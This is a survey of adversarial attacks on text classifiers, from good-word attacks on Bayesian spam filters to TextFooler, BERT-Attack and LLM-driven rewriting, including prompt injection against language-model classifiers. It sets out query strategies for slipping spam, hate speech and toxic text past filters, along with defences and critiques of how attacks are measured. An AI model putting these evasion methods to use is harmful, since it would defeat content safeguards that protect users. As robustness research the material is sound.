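A spammer who can't see a filter's weights can still guess at good words, or send test messages and watch which ones arrive. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, describes trying both attacks on POPFile, a naive Bayes filter, two years earlier. When he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the second attack, each message also contained a web bug, a remote image that lets the sender see when someone opens the message. He trained another Bayesian filter on the random words that got through and those that didn't. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that would get spam past that user's filter. Few spammers would send that many messages to one mailbox, and blocking remote images stops this attack.

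An easier method needs no test messages. In *spam classification breaker*, a post to a programmers' mailing list, Graham-Cumming (2004) reported that he had collected the uncommon words that appeared near his e-mail address in public, and that about 40% of them were good words for his own filter. This weakens Graham's argument that a filter trained on one person's mail is safe because spammers cannot read that mail.

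Also in 2004, Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, padded one short advertisement for a spyware remover with between 10 and 400 words, making 1,000 versions at each length. The filter CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes, which can also answer "unsure", classified 943 of the 1,000 versions with 100 common English words as legitimate, but none of those with 100 random dictionary words. Adding the original advertisement to its training data reduced the 943 only to 735. A single advertisement is limited evidence, and Graham-Cumming also notes the criticism that the test messages had very few headers, which most Bayesian filters rely on heavily.

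### Reverse engineering a linear filter

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) defines the attacker's problem formally. The attacker has one message that the filter blocks, one that it passes, and an ideal message, which is the spam they would most like to send. They can submit any message to the filter but learn only whether it passes. They must find a message that passes and differs as little as possible from the ideal one, with each change given a weight, but they don't have to learn the whole filter. The number of queries may grow only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the filter's description.

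Their main results concern linear classifiers, which, like naive Bayes, add up weights and compare the total with a threshold. Suppose first that every feature can take any numerical value. The attacker starts from the blocked message and changes one feature at a time to match the message that passes. When the label flips, the feature just changed must have a nonzero weight. The attacker then varies that feature to find the value at which the label flips. Each query halves the remaining interval, so 20 queries narrow it about a millionfold.

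Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged, so the attacker can set the size of this first weight to 1. Moving the feature one unit away from the boundary gives a message whose score is 1 away from the threshold. For each other feature i, the attacker measures the distance t(i) that it must move before the label flips again. Then

|w(i)| × t(i) = 1, so |w(i)| = 1 / t(i).

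A feature that has to move four units has a weight of one quarter, and the direction of the move gives the weight's sign. Once the attacker has the weights, the lowest-cost disguise changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Lowd and Meek prove that for any ε above zero, an attacker can use a polynomial number of queries to find a disguise that costs at most 1 + ε times the minimum.

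This method does not work on most spam filters, because a word is either present or absent and the attacker cannot change it by a fraction. Even deciding whether a given word ever affects the label is NP-hard. To see why, suppose this word has a weight of one half, the other words have whole-number weights, and the threshold is a whole number t. The word changes the label only if the weights of the other words in the message add up to exactly t. Finding numbers from a given list that add up to a given total is the subset-sum problem, for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

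Lowd and Meek therefore prove a weaker guarantee for present-or-absent words, on the condition that every added or removed word counts equally. The attacker starts from the legitimate message and lists the changes that separate it from the ideal spam. They drop any change the message doesn't need to pass the filter, then try to replace any two changes with a single new one, and repeat until neither step works. The attacker ends up with at most twice as many changes as the best possible disguise, without learning the filter's weights. If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes existed, its strongest change would lower the spam score at least as much as the two weakest changes on the current list together, and the attacker would already have made that swap.

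In tests on two filters trained on Hotmail messages, the method did better than its guarantee. More than half the disguises changed at most 17% more words than the minimum needed, and none changed over 50% more. Against naive Bayes, with a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median disguise changed 23 words and took 261,000 queries. Limiting the attacker to the 1,000 most common English words cut the median to 25,000 queries but increased the median number of changed words to 34. These medians leave out the roughly 16% of runs in which the program never found a first word that flipped the label. Lowd and Meek expected that a real attacker would start again from a different pair of messages.

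### One word list for many messages

Tens of thousands of queries are a lot for one disguised message, but a spammer can learn a list of good words once and add them to every message. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek tested this approach on filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled before May 2004. The test set held 10,000 messages that other users received in the first eight days of May.

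One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which for two classes is the same as logistic regression. Naive Bayes calculates each word's weight separately, while maximum entropy training adjusts all the weights together to predict the labels. Lowd and Meek set both thresholds so that each filter blocked 10% of legitimate mail. That is a high rate, though volunteers' labeling mistakes account for part of it. At these thresholds the maximum entropy filter had 31% fewer false negatives than naive Bayes, so a developer who looked only at clean test data would have chosen it.

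To compare attacks, Lowd and Meek rescaled each filter's weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding any set of words whose weights total −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through, an attack success rate of 50%. They calculated the number of words needed from the typical weight of the words on each list, so the figures below are estimates, not counts of delivered messages.

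An attacker who sends no queries has to guess which words the filter treats as good. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so much spam already contained them. The most frequent English words worked, but the attacker needed between 845 and 2,110 of them. Words that were much more frequent in ordinary text than in a public archive of spam worked far better. With Reuters news articles as the ordinary text, the attacker needed 112 words against naive Bayes and 735 against the maximum entropy filter. With messages from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, the attacker needed 257 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. The figures of 112 and 149 are the best results from four collections, and an attacker without feedback could not know which collection would work best against a given filter.

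An attacker who can query the filter first finds a message that it barely classifies as spam. In the invented example from the first section, "winner" alone scores 1.79 against a threshold of 1.70, so adding any word with a weight below −0.09 gets the message through. The attacker adds dictionary words one at a time and keeps those that change the label, stopping when the list is long enough. This attack needs fewer queries than the other of the two query attacks.

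The attack that needs more queries also ranks the good words, by adding spammy words to offset them. Suppose "prize" has a weight of +1.80. A message with "winner", "prize" and "meeting" scores 1.80, and the filter blocks it. With "thesis" in place of "meeting", the score is 1.64, and the message passes. The attacker can tell from these two results, without seeing the scores, that "thesis" is the stronger good word.

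| Attack | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy | Average queries (naive Bayes / maximum entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess, no queries | 112 | 149 | 0 / 0 |
| Any good words | 59 | 20 | 3,083 / 4,262 |
| Strongest good words | 29 | 9 | 61,982 / 68,987 |

The maximum entropy filter, the more accurate of the two, was slightly harder to fool by guessing but much easier to fool with queries, so clean accuracy ranked the filters in the wrong order for an attacker who can send test messages. The cause is a few good words with extreme weights, which an attacker can find with queries but mostly misses by guessing. On the common scale, the average good word had nearly the same weight in both filters, about −0.023 in one and −0.024 in the other. But the strongest good word had a weight of −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter, against −0.13 in naive Bayes. Getting the median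 blocked message past naive Bayes takes at least eight words, even if the attacker chooses the best ones, while two could be enough for the maximum entropy filter.

The word counts alone do not show which filter catches more spam under attack, because half of the blocked spam is a larger amount for a filter that blocks more to begin with. Lowd and Meek settled this in another experiment, where they added up to 100 words to each spam message from a list of 1,000 good words found by the attack that needed fewer queries. Naive Bayes let through 62.5% of the spam it had been blocking, and the maximum entropy filter let through 99.8%. Naive Bayes therefore caught more spam under attack, despite the maximum entropy filter's lead on clean mail.

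Lowd and Meek also retrained the maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights. Each attack then needed 60% to 100% more words, which would raise the nine words in the table to between 14 and 18. The filter was still easier to attack than naive Bayes. They thought that even smaller weights might make it more robust, but expected this to reduce accuracy on unattacked mail. They had picked the original penalty because it gave the best results on clean validation messages, but those results did not measure how much the large weights would help an attacker. When they changed the threshold to allow only 5% false positives instead of 10%, the filters became more vulnerable to good words.

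The number of queries worth sending depends on how many mailboxes the filter protects. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 queries reasonable for a word list that gets 10 million messages delivered, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. Graham-Cumming argued that a defender can easily defeat query attacks by cutting off all feedback, such as delivery errors and web bugs. That works for a private filter but not for a large mail provider, where the spammer can open an account and look in the inbox. Lowd and Meek point out that adding random errors to the filter's output doesn't help much either, since the attacker can send more test messages and average them out.

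### Retraining on attacked mail

Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. They split their 10,000 test messages in half and added good words to the spam in the first half, one at a time, until each message passed. If a message was still blocked after 100 words, they restored its original form. They then retrained each filter on the old training data plus this half, which they gave extra weight, and tested it on the second half.

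| Filter | Word list | Blocked spam lost before retraining | Blocked spam lost after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Any good words | 62.52% | −0.02% |
| Naive Bayes | Strongest good words | 87.22% | −1.38% |
| Maximum entropy | Any good words | 99.76% | −0.30% |
| Maximum entropy | Strongest good words | 99.94% | 0.15% |

A negative loss means the retrained filter blocked more spam than the original did before any attack. The retrained filters also blocked slightly more of the unedited spam. The figures probably overstate the benefit of retraining a little, because Lowd and Meek tried different weights for the new messages and kept the ones that gave the best test results.

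A more serious limitation is that the word lists came from queries to the original filters, and the paper reports no new queries to the retrained ones. The last column of the table therefore shows that retraining makes a used word list worthless, but not how many words or queries a new list would take. The retrained filter still adds up weights, so an attacker can run the same search on it, and the version that needs fewer queries took only 3,000 to 4,000 the first time. Retraining protects users for as long as the defender can update the filter faster than spammers can replace their lists, which Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" is the case. In the repeated game of Dalvi and colleagues, where the spammer responded to each new filter, neither side gained a lasting advantage.

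Retraining can also make a filter block more legitimate mail. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 experiment by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who added common English words to the spam used for both training and testing. Precision, the share of flagged messages that are spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. The filter blocked more legitimate messages because it had learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam.

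### Judging a message in parts

Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, looked for a defence that would not depend on having seen the attacker's words. They confirmed that training on padded spam helps, but pointed out that it works only if later spam contains the same good words. Their own filter divides each message into parts and labels the message spam if any part looks like spam. The probability that a message is legitimate is the product of the probabilities for its parts:

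P(message legitimate) = P(part 1 legitimate) × P(part 2 legitimate) × …

Suppose one part of a message has a 5% chance of being legitimate and another has a 90% chance, so their product is 4.5%. If the spammer pads the second part with good words until its probability reaches 99%, the product rises only to 4.95%, and the message still looks like spam. In a filter that adds up weights, enough good words would cancel out the suspicious ones.

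The result depends heavily on how the filter divides the message. Jorgensen and colleagues tried four ways of dividing it, including cutting the message in half and sorting its words into spammy, neutral and legitimate groups. They split 36,674 messages into batches in date order, training on each batch and testing on the next. In each test batch, they added up to 500 good words to half of the spam. The table gives the share of all spam caught when 90% of flagged messages are really spam.

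| Filter | Spam caught, no added words | Spam caught, 500 added words |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted into word groups | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| Cut in half | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Support vector machine | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |

Only half of the spam was padded, so a filter that missed every padded message would still catch about 50% of the spam. Performance on clean mail was again a poor guide to performance under attack. One measure that covers all possible thresholds is the probability that a filter rates a random spam message as more spammy than a random legitimate one. On clean mail, the word-group filter scored 0.946 on this measure, the lowest of the seven filters. With 500 added words it scored 0.933, the highest, while logistic regression fell from 0.981 to 0.702.

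A simpler defence is to ignore good words. When Jorgensen and colleagues tried this with logistic regression, padding no longer had any effect, but the filter never caught more than 72.3% of the spam. Good words help a filter recognise legitimate mail, so a filter that ignores them is less accurate whether or not it is under attack.

The attacks in the table used words a spammer might guess, and only about 10% of them were among the 500 features the filters used. Jorgensen and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knew the training data and the features and added every useful good word to every spam message. The ordinary filters then caught less than 6% of the spam. The word-group filter caught 74.3%, but almost a quarter of the messages it flagged were legitimate. The researchers considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes.

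Jorgensen and colleagues also designed an attack against one of their own defences. Cutting a message in half works if the spammer puts all the good words at one end, so they scattered the words through the text, three before and three after every six words of the original. The share of spam caught fell from 67.3% to 50.6%. Scattering makes no difference to the word-group filter, which ignores position. A more natural attack on that filter would be to disguise the suspicious words, for example by misspelling them, leaving the spammy group nearly empty. They left disguised words out of their study, so their results do not show how well the best defence would work against a spammer who had adapted to it.

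### Word lists borrowed from another filter

A spammer who cannot query the target may be able to learn good words from a different filter. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, found 11 good words by analysing a support vector machine trained on the Enron mail collection. They added these words to spam and tested it on filters built on BERT and GPT-2, two neural language models. Both filters had almost 99% clean accuracy and missed about 1% of unedited spam. When the words came after the first sentence, BERT missed 34.5% of the spam and GPT-2 missed 32.8%. Both missed all of it when the words came at the very beginning, but only 2.8% and 5.4% respectively when they came at the end.

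Tang and Li attribute the effect of position to how the models use early context. A simpler possible explanation is that both filters read only the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each message. Eleven rare names at the beginning could push most of the sales pitch past that limit, and words at the end of a longer message would never reach the model. Jorgensen and colleagues had found the same problem in a filter based on data compression, which by default read only the first 2,500 bytes of a message. It seemed fairly resistant to good words at the end, but when they raised the limit to 10,000 bytes, the share of spam it caught under attack fell to 62.7%.

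## Attack experiments on neural text classifiers

The filters that Lowd and Meek attacked add up word weights, so a few extreme weights can decide the label. In a neural network's layers of calculations, the effect of one word can depend on the words around it, but experiments since 2016 have mostly shown that changing a few words can still fool neural classifiers. With enough queries, or with access to the network's internals, researchers have often turned most of a classifier's correct labels into errors. Their methods grew out of research on images.

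### From images to words

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a neural network mislabel it. They found one for every image they tried, and people could hardly see the difference. The direction of the change mattered much more than its size. On images of handwritten digits with brightness from 0 to 1, changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise about 16 times as strong made the digits hard for people to read, but the network still labeled 51% of them correctly.

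A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step. Training a network means reducing its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. The gradient gives, for each input number, how fast the loss would change if that number rose slightly. The attacker moves every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

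new image = old image + ε × sign(gradient).

When each pixel could change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 (ε = 0.25), a type of network that normally misclassified about 1% of digits misclassified 89.4%. Goodfellow and colleagues compared good test scores to a Potemkin village, or false front, because the performance holds up only on naturally occurring data.

This method does not carry over directly to text, because a word cannot be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel's brightness can. Lowd and Meek encountered the same problem with spam filters in 2005. A neural network turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and an attacker can calculate the gradient for those numbers. But a small change to a word's embedding nearly always produces one that matches no word. Readers can also see every substituted word, whereas changes to an image can be invisible, and a single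 substitution, such as "bad" for "good", can reverse the meaning.

In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) attacked a recurrent network, which reads words in order and carries information forward from one to the next. The network had a vocabulary of 10,000 words, each represented by an embedding of 128 numbers. For a given word in a film review, their program calculated whether to raise or lower each number to weaken the network's answer. The adjusted numbers might not match any real word, so the program substituted the dictionary word whose embedding differed from the original's in the closest to those directions. It repeated this with other words until the label flipped. The reviews averaged 71 words, and changing about nine words in each made the network misclassify all 2,000 reviews.

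Those 2,000 reviews were from the training set, on which the network had scored 100%. It scored only 78% on new reviews, so the experiment does not measure accuracy under attack in the usual sense. The program also did not check grammar or meaning. One successful attack replaced "I" with "Excellent", producing "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night".

### Flipping single characters

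*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacks a classifier that reads text character by character, using the gradient to calculate which character to change. Spammers had earlier broken up suspicious words by hand. The paper, which Lowd co-wrote, traces its line of research back to the attacks on spam filters in 2004 and 2005.

The network represents each position in the text by a row of zeros with a single 1, which marks the character that stands there. Changing "a" to "b" lowers the entry for "a" by 1 and raises the entry for "b" by 1, so the estimated rise in the loss is

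gain(a → b) = gradient at b − gradient at a.

One forward and one backward pass through the network give this estimate for every possible flip. For a 200-character text and an alphabet of 70, testing each flip separately would take 13,800 passes. Flips can reinforce or cancel each other, so HotFlip keeps the ten most promising sets of flips at each stage and recalculates the gradient for each set. It treats insertions and deletions as series of flips.

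The test data came from AG News, a set of news items in four classes. The attacker could change up to 10% of the characters, and no edit could produce another word in the vocabulary, a rule meant to protect the meaning. Flips, which replace one character with another, succeeded on 98.16% of the texts without any other kind of edit. In a run that also allowed insertions and deletions, the attacker changed 4.18% of the characters on average. A single flip, from "mood" to "mooP", changed the classifier's label for a story about the South African township of Soweto from "World" to "Science/Technology", with 95% confidence. Random character changes succeeded much less often.

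A word-level classifier treats most misspellings as unknown words. A character-level classifier builds a representation of any string, which can be close to that of an unrelated word. When "local" was changed to "loral", the nearest word in one such network's internal representation was "moral".

Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried HotFlip on a word-level classifier of film reviews. They required each substitute to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and left very common words unchanged. Under these constraints, HotFlip found only 41 successful examples, 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labeled correctly. They concluded that such examples posed less of a threat to word-level models, but that conclusion did not hold for long. Gradient-guided swaps have also spread beyond classifiers. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026)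 describes their use in attacks that push planted passages up search rankings and attacks that append tokens to a language model's prompt.

### TextFooler, step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presented TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with near-synonyms and needs no gradient. The attacker can submit texts and see the predicted label and the classifier's confidence in it, but has no other information about the model or its training data.

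TextFooler starts by deleting each word in turn and measuring how far the score of the correct class falls:

importance of a word = score with the word − score without it.

If deleting a word flips the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new class's score to that word's importance. It then works through the words in order of importance, skipping very common ones such as "the". For each word, it collects up to 50 neighbours from a set of embeddings designed to place synonyms close together, and drops those that are a different part of speech. It tries each remaining candidate in the sentence, uses a separate language model to rate how similar the new sentence is to the old one, and drops candidates below a fixed similarity. If any of the remaining candidates flip the label, TextFooler chooses the one among them that keeps the sentence most similar, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the substitute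 that lowers the original class's score most and moves on to the next word.

Suppose a classifier is 94% confident that "a tedious and clumsy thriller" is an unfavourable review. (The scores are invented.) Removing "tedious" lowers its confidence to 71%, removing "clumsy" to 80%, and removing "thriller" to 93%, so the importance scores are 0.23, 0.14 and 0.01. TextFooler begins with "tedious". No candidate replacement flips the label, but "laborious" lowers the confidence to 62%, so TextFooler keeps it. For "clumsy", both "awkward" and "ungainly" push the confidence below 50%. The similarity model rates the sentence with "awkward" closer to the original, so TextFooler chooses it. The result is "a laborious and awkward thriller", which the classifier labels favourable.

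The simulated spammer in the 2004 synonym scenario did much the same thing, but knew every weight in the filter, and those weights were fixed. In a neural network, replacing one word can change the importance of another. TextFooler ranks the words only once, so it may change more words than it needs to, or miss substitutions that would fool the classifier. Unlike the 2004 program, it checks whether a synonym fits, and its part-of-speech filter should reject "liberate" as a substitute for the adjective "free". These checks sometimes fail, and TextFooler turned a sentence containing "shows" into "One man testify the ransom money to the other". They also make the attack harder. BERT's accuracy on short film reviews under attack was 11.5% with the sentence-similarity check and 6.2% without it.

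### What TextFooler did to three classifiers

Jin and colleagues attacked three classifiers on 1,000 test texts from each of five collections. WordCNN detects short phrases that help identify the class, WordLSTM is a recurrent network, and BERT is a language model pretrained on a large body of general text and then trained on the task. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after the attack.

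| Texts (average length in words) | WordCNN | WordLSTM | BERT | Words changed, BERT | Queries per text, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (20) | 78.0 → 2.8 | 80.7 → 3.1 | 86.0 → 11.5 | 16.7% | 166 |
| Long film reviews, IMDB (215) | 89.2 → 0.0 | 89.8 → 0.3 | 90.9 → 13.6 | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp reviews (152) | 93.8 → 1.1 | 96.0 → 2.1 | 97.0 → 6.6 | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG News (43) | 91.5 → 1.5 | 91.3 → 3.8 | 94.2 → 12.5 | 22.0% | 357 |
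| Real and fake news (885) | 96.7 → 15.9 | 94.0 → 16.4 | 97.8 → 19.3 | 11.7% | 4,403 |

For BERT, these falls correspond to attack success rates between 80% on fake news and 93% on Yelp, with a sampling error of about two points either way for 1,000 texts. TextFooler had a 96% success rate against WordCNN on short film reviews, while HotFlip had a 2% success rate against the same design of network on sentences from film reviews. TextFooler changed about three words in a typical sentence, whereas HotFlip's successful attacks changed one or two. TextFooler also accepted neighbours with an embedding similarity above 0.7 instead of 0.8. These modestly looser limits, together with a different search, were enough to make an apparently robust classifier fail on almost every text. Human raters would have to judge whether readers would accept the extra edits.

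Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the fake-news classifiers label a real article fake, but much harder to make them label a fake article real. Someone spreading false stories wants only the second change, so overall accuracy under attack overstates that person's chances of success.

Replacing a sixth of a text's words might confuse a classifier regardless of which words are chosen. To test this, Jin and colleagues reran the TextFooler attack on BERT, replacing the same share of words but choosing them at random. Accuracy on short film reviews fell from 86.0% to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. On AG News it fell to 80.8%, compared with 12.5%. Most of the full attack's damage therefore came from targeting the words the classifier relied on. Even the random run's 17.7-point drop on film reviews probably overstates the harm from careless editing, because TextFooler still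 picked the most damaging substitute for each word.

Texts that fooled one classifier mostly failed to fool the others. When Jin and colleagues gave BERT the IMDB reviews that had fooled WordCNN, it labeled 90.2% of them correctly, close to its 90.9% on unedited reviews. The IMDB attacks that transferred best were those made against WordLSTM and tested on WordCNN, which labeled 74.9% of the reviews correctly. Transfer was stronger in the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where accuracy on transferred examples was between 49% and 68%. An attacker who could not query the target classifier would have achieved little on IMDB by crafting texts against a different one. Tang and Li's spam experiment, in which words from one filter got a third of the spam past another, suggests that words typical of a whole class transfer better than substitutions tailored to one model and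 one text.

BERT was the most accurate of the three classifiers on every collection and also kept the most accuracy under attack. In Lowd and Meek's comparison, however, the more accurate filter was easier to defeat with queries, so clean accuracy has no fixed relation to robustness. Even in TextFooler's results, higher clean accuracy went with greater robustness only when classifiers were compared on the same texts. Excluding the fake news collection, BERT had its highest clean accuracy on Yelp reviews but its lowest accuracy under attack there. BERT's lead under attack was also small in absolute terms, at most 14 points, and shrank further within a year.

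### Substitutes from a language model

TextFooler's list of neighbours for a word is the same in every sentence. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a second copy of BERT to suggest words that suit the context. BERT was first trained to fill in hidden words, so it can propose likely words for any position. The program finds the important words by hiding each one in turn and measuring how far the classifier's score falls. When it looks for substitutes, it leaves the word visible so that BERT's suggestions stay closer to the original. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT could just as easily suggest "dog". BERT does not reliably separate synonyms from opposites, so for reviews the program uses a dictionary to remove opposites.

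| Texts | Accuracy under TextFooler | Accuracy under BERT-Attack | Words changed (TextFooler / BERT-Attack) | Queries per text (TextFooler / BERT-Attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 6.6% | 5.1% | 12.8% / 4.1% | 743 / 273 |
| IMDB reviews | 13.6% | 11.4% | 6.1% / 4.4% | 1,134 / 454 |
| AG News | 12.5% | 10.6% | 22.0% / 15.4% | 357 / 213 |
| Real and fake news | 19.3% | 15.5% | 11.7% / 1.1% | 4,403 / 1,558 |

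BERT-Attack lowered accuracy only two or three points more than TextFooler in most cases, but it needed far fewer edits and queries. In an 885-word news article, its edit rate of 1.1% amounts to about ten words. The same comparison included a genetic algorithm from 2018, which left BERT with 51% accuracy on AG News and 31% on Yelp. Anyone relying on that attack would have overestimated BERT's robustness by at least 40 points on AG News and 26 on Yelp. In one of the sentence-pair tasks, however, TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy to 4.0%, while BERT-Attack lowered it to 7.4%.

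Researchers still use BERT as a target. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) returned to genetic algorithms. Their program keeps a population of edited versions of a text, combines the more successful ones and makes further random substitutions, choosing words that suit the surrounding context. On short film reviews it cut BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5%, while two older attacks, BAE and A2T, left 36.5% and 59.8%. It also changed more of the text, replacing 20.7% of the words compared with 13.7% for BAE and 12.0% for A2T. On AG News it left BERT with 73.2%, whereas TextFooler had left a similar classifier with 12.5%. The papers limit edits differently, so these two figures are not strictly comparable, but both are upper bounds on robust accuracy and the lower one is more informative.

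### Language models as classifiers

Developers can now ask a large language model to label text without first training a classifier, an approach called zero-shot classification. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) tested two models released in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3-70B, on spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false political statements, all of which people have reasons to disguise.

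They also used language models to rewrite the texts. One model explains why the classifier chose its label, another turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth scores how close the result is to the original. If the label has not changed or the score is too low, the cycle repeats, up to eight times. The attacker sees only labels, and the average cost with GPT-4o was seven cents a text. The table compares this guided rewriting with two older attacks. In prompt injection, the attacker inserts a command for the model into the text. PromptAttack, from 2023, prompts a language model to make standard edits such as typos, synonyms or a paraphrase, without finding out what the classifier relied on.

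| Texts | Guided rewriting (GPT-4o / Llama) | Prompt injection (GPT-4o / Llama) | PromptAttack (GPT-4o / Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 51.5% / 63.5% | 0% / 38.1% | 1.0% / 0% |
| Other spam | 47.4% / 61.3% | 0.7% / 67.3% | 0% / 0% |
| Hate speech | 96.8% / 98.9% | 2.2% / 100% | 0% / 1.1% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% / 86.0% | 0% / 44.0% | 0% / 0% |
| False statements | 65.5% / 100% | 5.8% / 100% | 1.2% / 0% |

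PromptAttack alone would have made both models seem almost perfectly robust. However, the success rates for guided rewriting are probably too high. Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that the rewritten hate speech and toxic comments were often milder, and that spam often lost its links and phone numbers. A classifier makes no mistake when it passes a comment that is no longer hateful. The same doubt affects their transfer results. Rewrites that fooled one model also fooled classifiers not involved in the attack in 68% to 100% of cases. These rates are far above TextFooler's, but any good classifier would pass a text that has lost its offensive content.

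Other recent attacks only substitute words and see only the classifier's predicted labels, under a strict limit on queries. Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) allowed *PivotAttack* 100 queries per text. TextFooler could not rank all the words of an average Yelp review within that limit, since it needs one query for each of the 152 words. PivotAttack looks for a small group of words that, if kept, rarely lets the label change even when the other words do, and then replaces the words in that group. In the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", the group is "great" and "character".

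Against BERT, PivotAttack succeeded on 47.5% of short film reviews and 9.7% of Yelp reviews. Against a small version of Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5, the rates were 32.1% and 3.9% after fine-tuning (extra training on the task), and 44.1% and 16.1% without it. Fine-tuning made Qwen2.5 harder to attack on all five collections that Liang and colleagues tried. *LBA* (2026) tested another label-only attack for very small query budgets on three language models, using 500 film and Yelp reviews. On Yelp, its rate of changed words was 12.39% lower than the next best method's.

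Long reviews had seemed safe largely because attacks were limited to 100 queries. In *OASIS*, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) allowed 1,000 queries, with at most 10% of words changed and a high minimum similarity. Against the fine-tuned Qwen2.5, the older method LeapAttack succeeded on 3.4% of Yelp reviews with 100 queries and 58.8% with 1,000, although the limits on edits also differed between the two experiments. The OASIS attack runs three existing attacks in sequence on each text, sharing the 1,000 queries between them. This is a version of the attack bundling that Goodfellow recommended in 2018. The table gives success rates on Yelp reviews.

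| Attack | Qwen2.5, no task training | Qwen2.5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| VIWHard | 36.1% | 10.4% |
| LimeAttack | 38.3% | 16.2% |
| TextHacker | 13.4% | 32.0% |
| SSPAttack | 14.7% | 38.5% |
| TextHoaxer | 9.5% | 42.4% |
| LeapAttack | 32.2% | 58.8% |
| HQAAttack | 16.1% | 61.3% |
| OASIS (three attacks in sequence) | 40.1% | 64.2% |

Which model looks safer depends on the attack. Fine-tuning seems to cut the success rate by more than half under LimeAttack but to raise it almost fourfold under HQAAttack. Running several attacks makes the comparison more reliable, and by that measure the fine-tuned model was more fragile on Yelp reviews and Yahoo questions but less fragile on short film reviews and AG News. The result for Yahoo questions also differs markedly from PivotAttack's. Liang and colleagues report 93.5% success with 100 queries against Qwen2.5 without task training, while no attack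 in the later paper exceeded 51.5% with 1,000 queries. Model size, prompt wording or edit limits might explain the difference, and neither figure is a safe guide to language models in general.

*JevAdvBench* (2026) reports that classic small edits, such as substituting synonyms and adding distracting sentences, barely affect Jev, a recent model trained to make decisions with calibrated confidence, so that answers given with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. The benchmark therefore uses a stronger attacker, who writes the whole description on which Jev bases its decision.

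### Fixed edits and searched edits

The text-message experiment in *Evasion Attacks* used an attack at the weak end of this range. It applied a fixed series of edits that swapped letters for digits, as in "netw0rk cust0mer", added stray spaces and put a phrase such as "Thanks for your time" at the end. The edits were not tailored to the classifier, and they got no additional spam past it. Even TextFooler's random-word control was a stronger attack, since it still searched for the most damaging substitute.

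The same paper also reports gradient-based attacks on a classifier of handwritten digits with 98.63% clean accuracy. A single-step attack that changed each pixel by up to 0.15 reduced accuracy to 60.20%. Taking 20 smaller steps within the same limit reduced it to 32.47%, so testing only the single-step attack would have overestimated robustness by almost 28 points. The paper concludes that vulnerability depends strongly on whether the input is an image or a text. But the image and text experiments also differed in the strength of the attack, so either difference could explain the result.

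Experiments on similar text classifiers point to the strength of the attack. The spam classifier was a fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Chen and colleagues attacked other DistilBERT classifiers with up to 1,000 queries per text and succeeded on 44.8% of short film reviews and 75.1% of Yelp reviews. Spam may be harder to disguise than a restaurant review, but Tang and Li did get spam past BERT using borrowed good words.

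## Human studies of whether attacked texts keep their meaning

TextFooler's edits changed BERT's labels for most of the film reviews it had classified correctly, but the new labels were wrong only if the edited reviews still belonged to their original classes. In one example from *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacked texts, the attack changed "amateurish" to "enthusiastic". A classifier that labels the edited review favourable is right, but accuracy under attack counts that label as an error.

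Such cases may not be rare. An attack program keeps changing words until the label flips, and the surest way to flip a good classifier's label is to change what the text means. The better the classifier, the larger the share of successful attacks that are likely to rely on edits that change the meaning. Often the main safeguard is a minimum score on an automatic similarity measure, and researchers who lower that minimum can report a higher success rate. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, concluded that four well-known attacks succeed mainly by feeding the model poor data. They partly blame publishing incentives, because a record success rate is easier to publish than a careful one. If they are right, most of the gap between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack is measurement error.

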